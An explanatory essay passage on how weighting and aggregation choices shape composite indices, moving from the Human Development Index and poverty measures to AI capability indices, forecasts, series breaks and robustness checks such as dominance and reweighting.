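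Ravallion accepted that the old formula let high scores compensate too much for low ones, but he preferred the economist Satya Chakravarty's remedy, which raises each component's score to a power, such as a square root, before averaging. This still gives priority to weak dimensions, but a zero in one of them doesn't reduce the whole index to zero. Ravallion's version also treats income like the other components instead of taking its logarithm. Rodríguez objected that Ravallion gave no ethical reason for this.

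According to a later article, *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, Chakravarty's indices clearly have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI, but the HDI ranks countries more sensibly. Both can be true because rankings depend mostly on large differences between countries, while a trade-off concerns a small change within a single country. An index whose rankings look sensible can therefore still reward a harmful policy or, for AI, an update that makes a model worse.

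Sudhir Anand, an economist who had worked with Sen on the original index, raised a different objection, which *The Value of a Life-Year and the Intuition of Universality* recounts. He held that an extra year of life should count the same in a rich country as in a poor one. The old HDI met this condition in index points, because an extra year added the same number everywhere. With today's goalposts, an extra year would add 0.0051 to an arithmetic mean, but it adds only 0.0042 to the geometric mean in Benin. Anand's principle conflicts with UNDP's wish to let a dimension's priority depend on a country's other scores, and no choice of weights can satisfy both.

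### Letting readers set the weights

The OECD's Better Life Index, launched in 2011, lets users choose the weights. It covers 11 topics, including housing, income, jobs, health and life satisfaction. Users rate the importance of each topic from 0 to 5, and its weight is its share of the total of their ratings. Someone who rates health at 5 and everything else at 1 gives health a third of the weight. The index then takes a weighted arithmetic mean, so users can change how much a gain in one topic offsets a loss in another, but they can't cap the total offset.

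In the OECD's analyses of the ratings that users have shared, health, education and life satisfaction rank highest. These users chose to take part, so they may not represent the public. Averaging the ratings also makes the weights more similar, as it can with an expert panel. If the average ratings of all 11 topics lie between 3 and 4, for example, each topic's weight must be between about 7% and 12%. The ratings are more useful when each reader uses their own to weight the index. In a report to the UN's Statistical Commission, UNDP (2011) described a similar online tool that let people choose indicators, group them into dimensions and set their own weights.

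A further step is to publish the components without a total. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues report that a UN expert group on alternatives to GDP chose a set of separate indicators in 2026 and didn't propose a composite index. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of combining unlike things without using arbitrary weights or letting high scores in one area unrealistically offset low scores in another. In their own review, none of the 13 methods they compared met all nine of their conditions, which included penalising imbalance and respecting minimum standards. But the expert group also asked for a scientific committee to develop headline measures, so there is still demand for a single number.

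### Equal weights at two levels

The Multidimensional Poverty Index, which UNDP publishes with researchers at Oxford, keeps equal weights but limits the damage that a long list can do. It has three dimensions with a third of the weight each, and divides each third equally among that dimension's indicators:

- Health: nutrition and child mortality, 1/6 each
- Education: years of schooling and school attendance, 1/6 each
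- Standard of living: cooking fuel, sanitation, drinking water, electricity, housing and assets, 1/18 each

Each household's score is the sum of the weights of the indicators on which it falls below a minimum standard. A household counts as poor if its score is at least a third. The index is the share of people who are poor multiplied by their average score, so if 20% of people are poor and their average score is 50%, the index is 0.10.

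Suppose one household has an undernourished member and nobody with six years of schooling. Its total is 2/6, or 33%, so it counts as poor. Another has enough food and schooling but lacks electricity, clean water, proper sanitation, adequate housing and clean cooking fuel. Its total is 5/18, or 28%, so it doesn't. Under another form of equal weighting, with each of the ten indicators at 10%, the totals would be 20% and 50%, and only the second household would count as poor.

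The Artificial Analysis index nests its weights in the same way, and in both cases someone has to choose the top-level division.

The poverty index records all ten indicators for the same household, so it can show whether hardships fall on the same people. The HDI can't show this because its figures come from separate national statistics, and most capability indices have the same problem. If a model forgets an instruction in 20% of jobs and invents a fact in 20%, the share of jobs with at least one failure could be anywhere from 20% to 40%. Users care about that share, and evaluators can measure it only by checking the same jobs for both failures.

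### From countries to AI systems

Ravallion's calculation also applies to AI capability indices. Suppose a designer used a geometric mean for the ten AGI Score domains and replaced GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage with 1%. If a new model scored 2% on storage but its reasoning score fell from 70% to 35%, its total would be the same, because doubling one score offsets halving another. Few people would accept that trade. Designers can find such cases before publication by calculating how large a loss in one component would offset a gain in another, especially for systems with a score near the minimum.

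UNDP's justification for equal weights carries over much less well. People value health and education for themselves, so it makes sense to ask how much they value each. Most AI abilities are only means. A large working memory, for example, is valuable only for what it lets a model do for someone. UNDP itself calls income a means to human development and doesn't count every dollar equally. It uses a logarithm and a cap because extra income eventually stops helping. An AI index could treat speed similarly when a person is reading the model's answers, because they gain little once the text appears faster than they can read.

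The argument for a severe penalty at zero is also weaker for AI. UNDP set the minimum life expectancy at 20 years because no country in the twentieth century had a lower one, and a society whose members died before they could have children would disappear. An AI system can score zero on a test and still be useful, as GPT-5's results showed, so a designer who wants that zero to reduce the whole index to zero needs evidence that a system with that score is useless.

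Whether correlations should influence the weights depends on what an index is meant to measure. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues distinguish two models. In a reflective model, one hidden quantity causes all the scores, so they should correlate, and dropping one only loses some precision. In a formative model, the components together define what is being measured, so they needn't correlate, and dropping one changes what the index means. The Epoch Capabilities Index follows the reflective model. The AGI Score is closer to the formative one, since Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI partly by its breadth. If a statistical analysis gave memory a low weight, that would be a reasonable correction to the Epoch index, but it would change the definition of the AGI Score.

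Countries and AI developers also respond differently to being scored. Alkire notes in *Measures of Human Development* that institutions create international indices partly to expose poor performance and "incentivize positive change". If a government raises life expectancy to climb the ranking, its people still live longer, but a developer can raise a model's test score by training it on similar questions, with little or no gain in the ability the test is meant to measure.

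The HDI is somewhat vulnerable to this, because expected schooling counts the years children spend in class, not what they learn. Klugman and Kovacevic would have liked to adjust for quality, but comparable test results existed for fewer than 50 countries. Still, filling classrooms takes years, and expected schooling is only one of two measures in the education component, which makes up a third of the index. An AI company can train for a particular test in weeks and has most to gain from the test with the largest weight, so a high weight can make a component of an AI index less trustworthy.

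UNDP gets its figures for the Human Development Index from international agencies that standardise the data, not directly from national governments. An AI index can similarly use only scores that independent evaluators have measured with private questions. Developers could still see which abilities have the most weight, but they would have to improve those abilities to benefit.

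## How weights change forecasts of future systems

An index's weights come from people, markets and AI systems that exist now, so a forecaster who extends the index assumes that the same weights will suit future systems.

| Weights or rule | Assumption about future systems | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | A point gained in any domain counts the same | Most new gains come in a domain where they no longer help anyone |
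| Human factor loadings | Machine abilities depend on each other as human ones do | Systems reason like experts without a lasting memory |
| Economic shares | Today's mix of work persists | Automation makes some work so cheap that spending moves elsewhere |
| A single fitted axis | Abilities keep rising together | Developers specialise, or train mainly for a few domains |
| A bottleneck rule | The weakest ability limits what people can use a system for | Tools or human helpers make up for the weakness |

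Each assumption has to hold for longer in a forecast than in a ranking. A buyer comparing this year's models can use 2026 spending shares if they are right for 2026, but a forecast for 2032 is sound only if they stay right for six more years. Some designers knowingly use a false assumption. Ho and colleagues accept that one number can't capture everything a model can do, but chose a single axis to see how well the simplest version would work.

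### One profile, five dates

In a hypothetical example, some forecasters agree about how two abilities will develop. Ability F starts at 40 and gains 20 points a year until it reaches its maximum of 100 after three years. Ability S starts at 20 and gains 6 points a year. The forecasters want to know when an index of the two will reach 80.

With equal weights, the index is 30 + 13t after t years, until F stops rising at year three. From then on it is 60 + 3t, which reaches 80 at about year 6.7. The table gives the results for this rule and four others.

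| Rule | Index now | Gain in year 1 | Gain in year 4 | Years to reach 80 | Years to reach 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on F, 0.2 on S | 36 | 17.2 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Equal weights | 30 | 13.0 | 3.0 | 6.7 | 11.7 |
| 0.2 on F, 0.8 on S | 24 | 8.8 | 4.8 | 9.2 | 12.3 |
| Equal geometric mean | 28 | 11.2 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 11.7 |
| Minimum | 20 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 12.5 |

The time to reach 80 ranges from 2.6 to 10 years, although the forecast for F and S is the same in every row. Better evidence about AI couldn't settle the disagreement, because the forecasters already agree about both abilities.

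A higher threshold brings the dates closer together. The forecasts range from 9.2 to 12.5 years for a score of 95, and every weighting rule gives 13.3 years for 100. Khoja and Hiscott's forecast that a model will pass 95% on the AGI Score is therefore less sensitive to the weights than a forecast for 80% would be.

A small change in the weights can change the forecast a lot when F's weight is near 0.5. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 shortens the time the index takes to reach 80 from 6.7 years to 5. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 shortens that time by only about four months, because at both weights the index passes 80 before F reaches its maximum.

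The weights also determine which uncertainties a forecaster should study. If S gained 8 points a year instead of 6, the equal-weight index would reach 80 in 5 years instead of 6.7, but the index with 0.8 on F would reach it only about a month sooner. If F gained 30 points a year instead of 20, the index with 0.8 on F would reach 80 in 1.7 years instead of 2.6. The equal-weight index would still take 6.7 years, because F would reach its maximum long before then at either rate.

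Extrapolating the index instead of the separate abilities adds another error. Over two years, the equal-weight index has risen from 30 to 43 to 56. A straight line through those points reaches 80 after 3.8 years, almost three years too early, because the index doesn't show that F is about to reach its maximum. Extrapolating F and S separately and then combining them gives the right date. Once F reached its maximum, the index's yearly gain would fall from 13 points to 3, and a reader might conclude that AI progress had slowed by about three quarters, even though the yearly gain under the minimum rule would not have changed.

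### Past agreement between weightings

If different weightings have given similar results so far, that is weak evidence that the choice of weights will not affect forecasts. In the same example, F and S both rise in a straight line during the first three years, so every weighted average of them does too. Any two of these averages have a correlation of exactly 1, because correlation does not depend on how fast each one rises. Yet the index with 0.8 on F reaches 80 more than six years before the index with 0.8 on S.

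Correlations between abilities are better evidence when measured across models released at about the same time, because they don't depend on a shared upward trend. Weights matter little while abilities correlate strongly, as the formula for comparing weighted and unweighted averages showed. But those correlations come from systems that companies built in similar ways, from similar text and for similar customers, and they could weaken once developers specialise.

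Suppose one company trains its next system mainly for F and scores 100 on F and 40 on S, while a rival scores 60 and 80. The first system leads by 88 to 64 if F has a weight of 0.8 and S has 0.2, but trails by 52 to 76 if the weights are swapped. A buyer could not choose between these results based on agreement among earlier systems, however strong.

Adding more benchmarks doesn't necessarily help either. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka (2026) doubts that distortions in individual benchmarks cancel out in a large collection, because the same pressures influence which benchmarks researchers build. She suggests that 20 benchmarks showing the same trend may be worth about three independent pieces of evidence.

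### Have gains become more uneven?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* provides the most direct evidence from 2026. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a curve that rises to infinity on a fixed date, to four measures of progress: its own capabilities index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, the test of machine-learning programming.

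Progress on the first three measures had sped up. A pair of straight lines fitted best, one for models that reason at length before answering and one for models that don't. The reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best, with no sign of a change in pace.

Epoch AI points out that the three accelerating measures are mostly about programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted these subjects, and computers can check the answers, so they suit reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up. If it has not, programming and mathematics have become more like F, while other abilities may be more like S.

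This is plausible, but the four measures don't test it. WeirdML also involves programming, and a computer can score it, so it isn't a hard-to-check task. Epoch AI attributes the missing acceleration to WeirdML giving a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. The analysis also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change.

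*The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI's July newsletter, introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems learn from experience, and reported that they struggle to do so. Learning from experience is close to long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero in 2025. The EBR-bench result shows only how models were doing in July, and a forecast also needs to account for how fast they are improving.

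Krakauer's finding that a single dimension explained less of the variation among recent models also suggests that gains have become more uneven, though it is based on very few models. The evidence overall supports the same conclusion, but only weakly. A firmer answer would require scoring each year's leading models on the same broad profile.

### Breaks in a series

A forecaster also needs past values that all measure the same thing. When the publisher of an index changes the tests or weights, the old and new values belong to different series, even if the index keeps its name.

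A break of this kind occurred when version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index replaced version 3 and the best score fell from 73 to 50. According to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie*, the company had removed a mathematics contest, a coding test and a general-knowledge test. It added a test of factual accuracy, a set of practical tasks from 44 professions, and a set of physics research problems. A single line plotted through both versions would show AI ability falling by almost a third, though no model had got worse. The slope changes too, because one point on the new tests may take more or less improvement than one point on the old ones.

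Statistical offices face the same problem when they measure inflation. A fixed-base price index follows the cost of one basket of goods, with quantities taken from a base year. Only a change in prices can move it, which makes it easy to interpret, but the basket goes out of date. A basket from 1990 would include camera film and no mobile data. A chained index measures each year's price change with a recent basket, then multiplies the yearly changes together. Each comparison uses the same basket for both years, so replacing the basket doesn't itself move the index.

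A fixed-base capability index would keep the same tests and weights for years, giving forecasters a consistent series until the best models approached full marks. The publisher could instead chain the index by scoring the same models on the old and new versions and carrying forward only the changes within each version.

If one model scored 73 on the old version of an index and 50 on the new, the publisher could link the two versions by adding 23 points to every new score or by multiplying every new score by 73/50. A later model that scored 56 on the new version would get 79 by the first method and 82 by the second. Full marks on the new version would become 123 or 146, so a linked score no longer shows how close a system is to the maximum. After a few such links, a forecast of when the index will reach 80 or 95 means little.

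Changing weights can also make a chained index drift. Suppose a company's next model gains 20 points on F in a year when F has a weight of 0.8, so the index rises by 16. The following model loses those 20 points, but the publisher has since made the weights equal, so the index falls by only 10. The index ends 6 points higher even though the scores are back where they started.

In the forecast for F and S, suppose the publisher drops F when it reaches its maximum and continues the equal-weight index from 69 using S alone. The index then gains 6 points a year instead of 3 and reaches 80 after 4.8 years instead of 6.7. Replacing a saturated test is usually sensible, but here it would make the forecast date almost two years earlier with no change in the abilities.

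Epoch AI avoids visible breaks in its index by recalculating the whole history. It fits all models and benchmarks together, so new data can slightly change a model's value even when the model's own results haven't changed, according to Epoch AI's FAQ. Changes in method can have larger effects. GPT-5 nano scored 138.8 at its high setting in an older Epoch AI table, which listed each setting separately, and 141.1 in a newer one, which gives one value per model. That difference equals about two months of progress by the best models, so a forecaster should take every value from the same edition.

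### What forecasters have drawn from the Epoch trend

Ho and colleagues used their index for several forecasts. Among models that were the best available at release, they found that capability had risen by 0.55 units a year on the scale they used then, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. One unit is about 24 points on the published index, so the trend was about 13 points a year. Extending it for three years gave a score of about 4.4 units in October 2028, or roughly 192 points on the published index.

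The trend has held so far. A line rising 13 points a year from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 reaches 161 in June 2026. Epoch AI's score for Claude Fable 5 that month is 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159 to 166.

A score of 192 doesn't tell anyone what such a model could do, so Ho and colleagues converted their forecast into a METR time horizon:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

Here C is capability in the original units, and each extra unit multiplies the horizon by about 40. They forecast a horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The formula gives a different answer. It converts a score of exactly 4.4 to about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of continuous time or 48 working weeks of 40 hours.

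The formula also magnifies small uncertainties. Over three years, trends of 0.45 and 0.67 units a year end up 0.66 units apart, and the higher trend gives a time horizon more than 11 times as long. That is about the ratio between the ends of the forecast interval. An error in the weights that shifted the trend by a similar amount would change the forecast about as much.

Some forecasts also depend on why the index is rising. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability by a factor of about six each year. If companies stopped increasing the computing power they use for training, better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 units a year. A forecaster who expects such a halt would predict a gain of 0.9 units over three years instead of 1.65, and a time horizon about a sixteenth as long. But these estimates depend on three families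 of Meta's Llama models, and the range for the yearly reduction in computing power runs from no reduction to a factor of 50.

A third use is as an alarm. Ho and colleagues suggest that if AI systems began to speed up AI research, the index might show it early enough for people to respond. In simulations with moderate noise, their method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. It also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations where the pace hadn't changed, so they recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation.

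Applied to real data, the method detected an increase in the pace of improvement from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that the pace rose from about 8 points a year to 15 in the same month.

The size of this acceleration depends on where the series starts. In Epoch AI's table, the best score rose only from 126.2 in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, to 127.6 in April 2024. That is 1.3 points a year, which would make the later pace of 15 more than ten times as fast. Epoch AI gets its earlier pace of 8 points a year by extending the series back to December 2021, but it warns that values before 2023 are very uncertain. Even GPT-4's score has a 90% interval 9 points wide, which is more than a year's progress at 8 points a year.

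### The y-axis argument

Calling any of this an acceleration assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no existing measure of AI capability meets this condition. A one-degree rise on a thermometer is the same amount of warming wherever it starts, but a capability index may rank systems correctly even if its points don't represent equal amounts of progress.

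The choice of scale is a serious problem for claims about the speed of progress. If a series of models scores 10, 20 and 30 in successive years, progress looks steady. Squaring the scores gives 100, 400 and 900, and progress appears to accelerate. Taking logarithms makes it appear to slow down. The models rank in the same order on all three scales, and the data alone can't show on which scale equal differences in score represent equal gains in capability.

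The Epoch index and METR's time horizons are a real example. By Ho and colleagues' formula, a steady rise of 0.55 units a year on the index corresponds to a time horizon that grows more than sevenfold every year. Lewis points out that the steady rise on one chart and the explosive rise on the other are essentially the same trend plotted on different vertical axes.

Neither axis is obviously the right one. METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, that update would have been a larger advance than all of AI's progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that time horizons may grow exponentially because the time people need for a task rises steeply as it becomes harder for them. Steady improvement in AI would then produce exponential growth in time horizons.

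The steps in the Epoch index come from the curve that converts benchmark scores into capability. Replacing that curve with another for all benchmarks at once makes little difference to the overall trend. Lewis is more worried by the assumption that the benchmarks' curves differ only in difficulty and slope. He finds that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones.

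If a model's score rises from 27% to 50%, it has gained about 10 points of capability on a test with a slope of 0.1, but less than 7 on a test with a slope of 0.15. The Epoch method estimates each test's slope, so steeper tests needn't cause an error if the curves have the right shape. If they don't, a change in the tests could look like a change in the models. Many of the newer benchmarks also test the multi-step reasoning and coding that reasoning models are good at. The meaning of "general capability" may therefore have moved towards those models' strengths just as they appeared, which would have the same effect as changing the weights.

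METR's measure might have a similar fault, because it combines short software actions with longer tasks. If a model's chance of completing a single step rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing a task of ten independent steps rises from 35% to 60%, so the same improvement looks five times as large on the longer task. Lewis finds that progress on METR's tasks speeds up at about the point where models have mastered the short actions and their remaining gains come from the longer tasks. If he is right, the two measures are not independent evidence of an acceleration in 2024, since both could show one because they moved to tests that magnify progress.

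He calls this evidence "far from conclusive". The benchmarks may have become steeper and the Epoch method may have correctly accounted for this, in which case the acceleration was real.

### The best reply

Epoch AI says that a 10-point rise on its scale should, in theory, be equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150, but that other things people care about needn't rise in proportion. When the index came out, for example, a 5-point gain corresponded to a doubling of the METR time horizon.

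Epoch AI's April analysis is the best evidence that the acceleration wasn't just a result of how the chart was drawn. Epoch AI judged each curve by how well it predicted later results not used in the fit, mainly over the following six months. It repeated the analysis with four ways of selecting and spacing the data, and the conclusions held in all four. One of the four filled in values between releases, so that a company couldn't appear to speed up progress merely by releasing models more often.

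This answers the objection that the trend depends on the choice of models or release dates, but not the objection that the scales are uneven, because all four treatments use the same scores. If the newer tests exaggerate progress, an accelerating curve will also predict results on those tests better than one without acceleration.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, as Lewis would expect of a single benchmark that doesn't join older tests to newer ones. But the limits on attempts and tools and the short record, which Epoch AI points to, could equally explain the result, so it doesn't decide between the two explanations. It's therefore reasonable to accept that benchmark results improved faster after 2024 but remain unsure how much faster the underlying abilities improved.

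Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad alternative, because a doubling of unemployment matters whatever one thinks about intelligence. They would also show whether higher scores lead to more useful work. He notes that while time horizons rose from about one hour to five, METR's studies of programmers using AI went from finding a 20% loss of productivity to a 20% gain, though the second result had many caveats. But revenue isn't safe to extrapolate either. A commenter on his essay observes that if Anthropic's revenue continued its recent trend, it would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

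An uneven scale does less harm to forecasts that depend only on the order of systems. In Epoch AI's table, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scores 157.3. The first model to pass that score was GPT-5.4 Pro in March, so Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind. Squaring every score, or taking its logarithm, would leave that lag unchanged. For the same reason, a forecast of when Moonshot will match a particular existing model is safer than a forecast of when it will reach a score of 180. Different weights could still change the lag by changing which model scored higher.

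## Testing and reporting a weighted index

Nobody can prove that an index's weights are correct, but an author can test which conclusions depend on them. These checks take little work because they reuse scores the author already has. They will persuade a critic only if the author made certain decisions before seeing those scores.

### Before the scores come in

An author should first write down the decision the index is meant to inform. Someone choosing software for an insurance office and someone forecasting scientific research need different weights, and without a stated use a critic has no standard for calling any weight wrong. The handbook that the OECD wrote with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre also begins with a theoretical framework that defines what the index measures, and it places robustness tests after weighting and aggregation.

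The author should then decide on the components, their grouping, the scales, the weights and the aggregation rule, and publish them with a date. It helps to list the other defensible weightings at the same time, because an author who chooses them later can leave out one that reverses the ranking. The author should also say in advance how small a lead will count as a tie.

Once an index is in use, its maintainers know how current models score, so they can no longer choose weights without that knowledge. But they can announce the next version's weights in advance and apply them first to models released after the announcement.

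### Comparisons that no weights can reverse

One system dominates another if it scores at least as high on every component and higher on at least one. No set of non-negative weights can then put the other system ahead, because the lead is the sum of each weight times the gap on that component, and none of those products is negative. The two systems tie only if all the weight falls on components where their scores are equal.

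Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, prove that one system ranks at least as high as another under every set of weights if and only if it scores at least as high on every component. If the lower-ranked system is ahead on even one component, giving that component all the weight reverses the order. Comparing the two systems' scores component by component therefore shows whether any set of weights would reverse their ranking.

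Changing a test's scale also does not affect dominance, because it alters the size of the gaps between systems but not which one is ahead. Dominance is therefore useful when people dispute the normalisation as well as the weights. Under a geometric mean or a minimum, a dominant system still scores at least as high as the one it dominates, since raising a score never lowers either measure.

Foster and colleagues found that a significant proportion of country comparisons on the older, additive Human Development Index held under all weights. In *Composite Indices*, Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2013) link this proportion to Kendall's tau, a measure of how often two components rank pairs the same way. With two components and no tied scores, the proportion is (1 + tau)/2, so if coding and memory have a tau of 0.6, 80% of comparisons hold under all weights. Adding components can lower this proportion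 but not raise it.

One system rarely beats a close rival on every test. If two systems were equally good and each of ten tests were a coin toss, one or the other would win all ten only about once in 500 comparisons. If one system wins every test but one, the exception may be noise, so an author should check whether the gap on that test is larger than its margin of error before concluding that the ranking depends on the weights.

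### How much weight would reverse a lead

When neither system dominates, Foster and colleagues measure how much of the weight a critic would have to reassign to reverse the ranking. The calculation starts with the leader's advantage under the published weights, L. The analyst then finds the component on which the trailing system is furthest ahead and calls that gap G. Suppose a critic may reassign a share ε of the total weight in any way, while the rest keeps its published proportions. The critic does most damage by putting the whole share on the component with gap G, which changes the lead to

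(1 − ε)L − εG

This reaches zero when ε is

L ÷ (L + G)

which is the robustness of the comparison. It is close to 0 for a fragile lead and 1 for a lead that no weights can reverse.

On the Vals Index, which weights sectors by their share of GDP, Claude Fable 5.2 leads Gemini 4 Neon by 70.1 to 69.2, so L is 0.9. Neon's largest advantage is on tax work, where it scores 55 and Fable scores 32, so G is 23. The robustness is 0.9/23.9, or about 4%. Neon would lead if the weight of tax rose from 3% to a little over 7% and the other weights shrank in proportion.

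Unlike dominance, this measure depends on the normalisation, because L and G both depend on how far apart the scores are. It also describes the worst case. A robustness of 4% is damaging when the critic's preferred weights are reasonable, as they are here, but much less so when the reversal requires giving more weight to a test that nobody cares about. Foster and colleagues calculated robustness for comparisons among the top ten countries on the Human Development Index and found that it was low for many of them.

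### Alternative and random weights

The next step is to recompute the index with equal weights and with each alternative on the author's list, and to publish every result. It is also worthwhile to leave out one component at a time, to see whether the ranking depends on a single test.

The OECD handbook recommends varying the other choices, including the normalisation and the aggregation rule. In an example comparing countries, da Silva Vieira and colleagues found that methods allowing compensation produced similar rankings, but that the choice of aggregation method in general changed the rankings significantly. A ranking that stays the same across ten versions of an arithmetic mean may still change under a geometric mean.

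A list of alternatives includes only the weightings that someone thought of. An author can test many more by drawing thousands of random sets of weights and reporting how often each system comes first. These frequencies depend on how the author draws the weights. Suppose system P beats system Q by 6 points on coding but trails by 2 on knowledge and 3 on memory. With equal weights, P leads by a third of a point.

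| How the author draws the weights | Share of draws in which P leads |
|---|---|
| Every set of non-negative weights is equally likely | 50% |
| A random number from 0 to 1 for each component, divided by their total | 58% |
| Every set with at least 20% on each component is equally likely | 59% |
| As in the first row, but only if coding ≥ knowledge ≥ memory | 100% |
| As in the first row, but only if memory ≥ knowledge ≥ coding | 1% |

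Both of the first two rows could be described as "random weights", and a programmer might use either without thinking about it. With 10,000 draws, the error from chance is only about half a percentage point, but taking more draws wouldn't help determine which row is right. A result of 58% therefore doesn't mean that P has a 58% chance of being the better system.

Random weights also depend on how the list of tests is divided. If every test's weight is drawn from the same distribution, an index with five coding tests and one memory test will give coding five sixths of the total weight on average. Drawing weights for the categories first, then randomly dividing each category's weight among its tests, avoids this.

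Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, complain that earlier studies gave too little guidance on which alternative weights to test. If people can at least agree on limits for each weight, they can check the worst case for the leader instead of drawing weights at random. The worst case puts as much weight as the limits allow on the components where the leader trails most. If each of the three weights must lie between 30% and 40%, the worst case for P is 30% on coding, 30% on knowledge and 40% on memory. P and Q then tie, so P can't lose. If the limits are 25% and 50%, Q can win by half a point.

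### Two models at 53

In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, each at its highest effort setting. The table shows the seven components on which one model was clearly ahead. Several of the Fable scores come from a 1 September announcement by Artificial Analysis (2026), and most of the Astra scores come from *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The table shows both Elo ratings after the index's usual conversion. *GPT-6 Astra (Non-reasoning)* (Artificial Analysis) lists the conversion for this version.

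| Component | Weight | Fable 5.1 | Astra | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 15% | 59.7 | lower | Fable |
| GDPval-AA (tasks from 44 occupations) | 10% | 67.7 | about 65 or lower | Fable |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 10% | 62.0 | lower | Fable |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 10% | 52.0 | 59.1 | Astra |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 10% | lower | 31 | Astra |
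| AutomationBench-AA (business workflows) | 5% | lower | 68.5 | Astra |
| Avoiding made-up answers | 5% | 27.4 | 49 | Astra |

Fable leads on components that make up 35% of the weight, and Astra leads on components that make up 30%. The remaining 35% is on factual accuracy, long-context reasoning, Humanity's Last Exam and a set of physics problems.

A small change in weights would break the tie between Astra and Fable. Both totals round to 53, so they differ by less than 1 point before rounding. Astra leads by 21.6 points on made-up answers, so moving 5 percentage points of weight from SciCode to that test would shift the gap in Astra's favor by at least 1.08 points (5% of 21.6). That would put Astra ahead whichever model led before rounding. Moving 5 points the other way would drop made-up answers from the index and put Fable ahead. If the unrounded totals were exactly equal, any shift of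 weight between these two tests would break the tie.

Five points is a small change for this index, since Artificial Analysis moved 12 points of weight into the general category between June and September. If Fable was slightly ahead before rounding, the robustness of its lead was below 1/(1 + 21.6), or about 4%. This calculation assumes that Fable's rate of made-up answers stayed the same after Artificial Analysis upgraded its grading for version 4.2 on 4 September.

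Chance may also matter. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, and each model attempted each task three times. Astra's lead of 7.1 percentage points is therefore about 14 more successes in 198 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 5 points. A rerun could easily change this test's contribution by half an index point, which might be more than the gap between the two totals.

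Weights designed for particular jobs break the tie in Fable's favour. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* gives results for a minor revision of the index, on which the two models still tied at 53. Fable led by 56 to 55 for finance, 60 to 57 for strategy and operations, and 60 to 59 for legal work. These three indices use only tests from the general index, so the leads come from reweighting alone. All three leave out Terminal-Bench, one of Astra's strengths, but also SciCode, one of Fable's. Fable led by 58 to 52 for healthcare, but that index includes a medical test that the general one lacks.

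An office that does mostly strategy work has some reason to prefer Fable, and a team that works at the command line has some reason to prefer Astra. Someone with no view about the weights could treat the models as tied and compare their prices. Tasks in the index cost an average of $3.26 with Astra and $7.63 with Fable.

### Warning signs for a reader

A change to an index's weights or tests can mislead readers if its author doesn't recompute past scores. The same model, Fable 5.1, scored 66 on the version in use on 1 September and 53 on version 4.3 about a week later. Artificial Analysis published new scores for other leading models at the same time, so readers could still compare them. Older models are a bigger problem. Raschka found pages on the company's site for 87 of the models in his catalogue, but by 2 November only 15 had a total on version 5.0. He keeps the two versions' scores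 in separate fields and marks missing totals as unavailable, so that nobody mistakes a change of tests for progress.

Some revisions leave an index's new scores roughly comparable with its old ones. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade some answers and reported slightly higher scores with largely the same ranking. The size of the change is more informative than a new version number, but readers can only judge it if the author scores the same models with both the old and new versions.

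A lead smaller than the effect of reasonable reweighting also deserves little trust. Equal sector weights would reverse Fable 5.2's lead over Neon on the Vals Index, so a headline about that lead would mostly reflect the choice of weights.

If an author publishes no component scores, readers can't test for dominance or try other weights. They also can't check the arithmetic. GPT-6 Astra gained 6 points over GPT-5.6 Sol on version 4.3, and Artificial Analysis published enough detail to account for most of it:

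| Component | Change from Sol to Astra | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding made-up answers | +41 points | +2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | +19 points | +1.9 |
| AA-Briefcase | about +90 Elo | +0.7 |
| AutomationBench-AA | about +9 points | +0.4 |
| GDP.pdf | +4 points | +0.4 |
| Factual accuracy | +4 points | +0.4 |
| GDPval-AA | about −45 Elo | −0.2 |

These add up to about 5.6 points, which fits the published gain, allowing for rounding and the other four tests. The largest effect comes from a component with only 5% of the weight, because Sol made up an answer to 92% of the questions it didn't get right, while Astra did so for 51%. A reader who saw only the totals might have thought Astra was a little better at everything.

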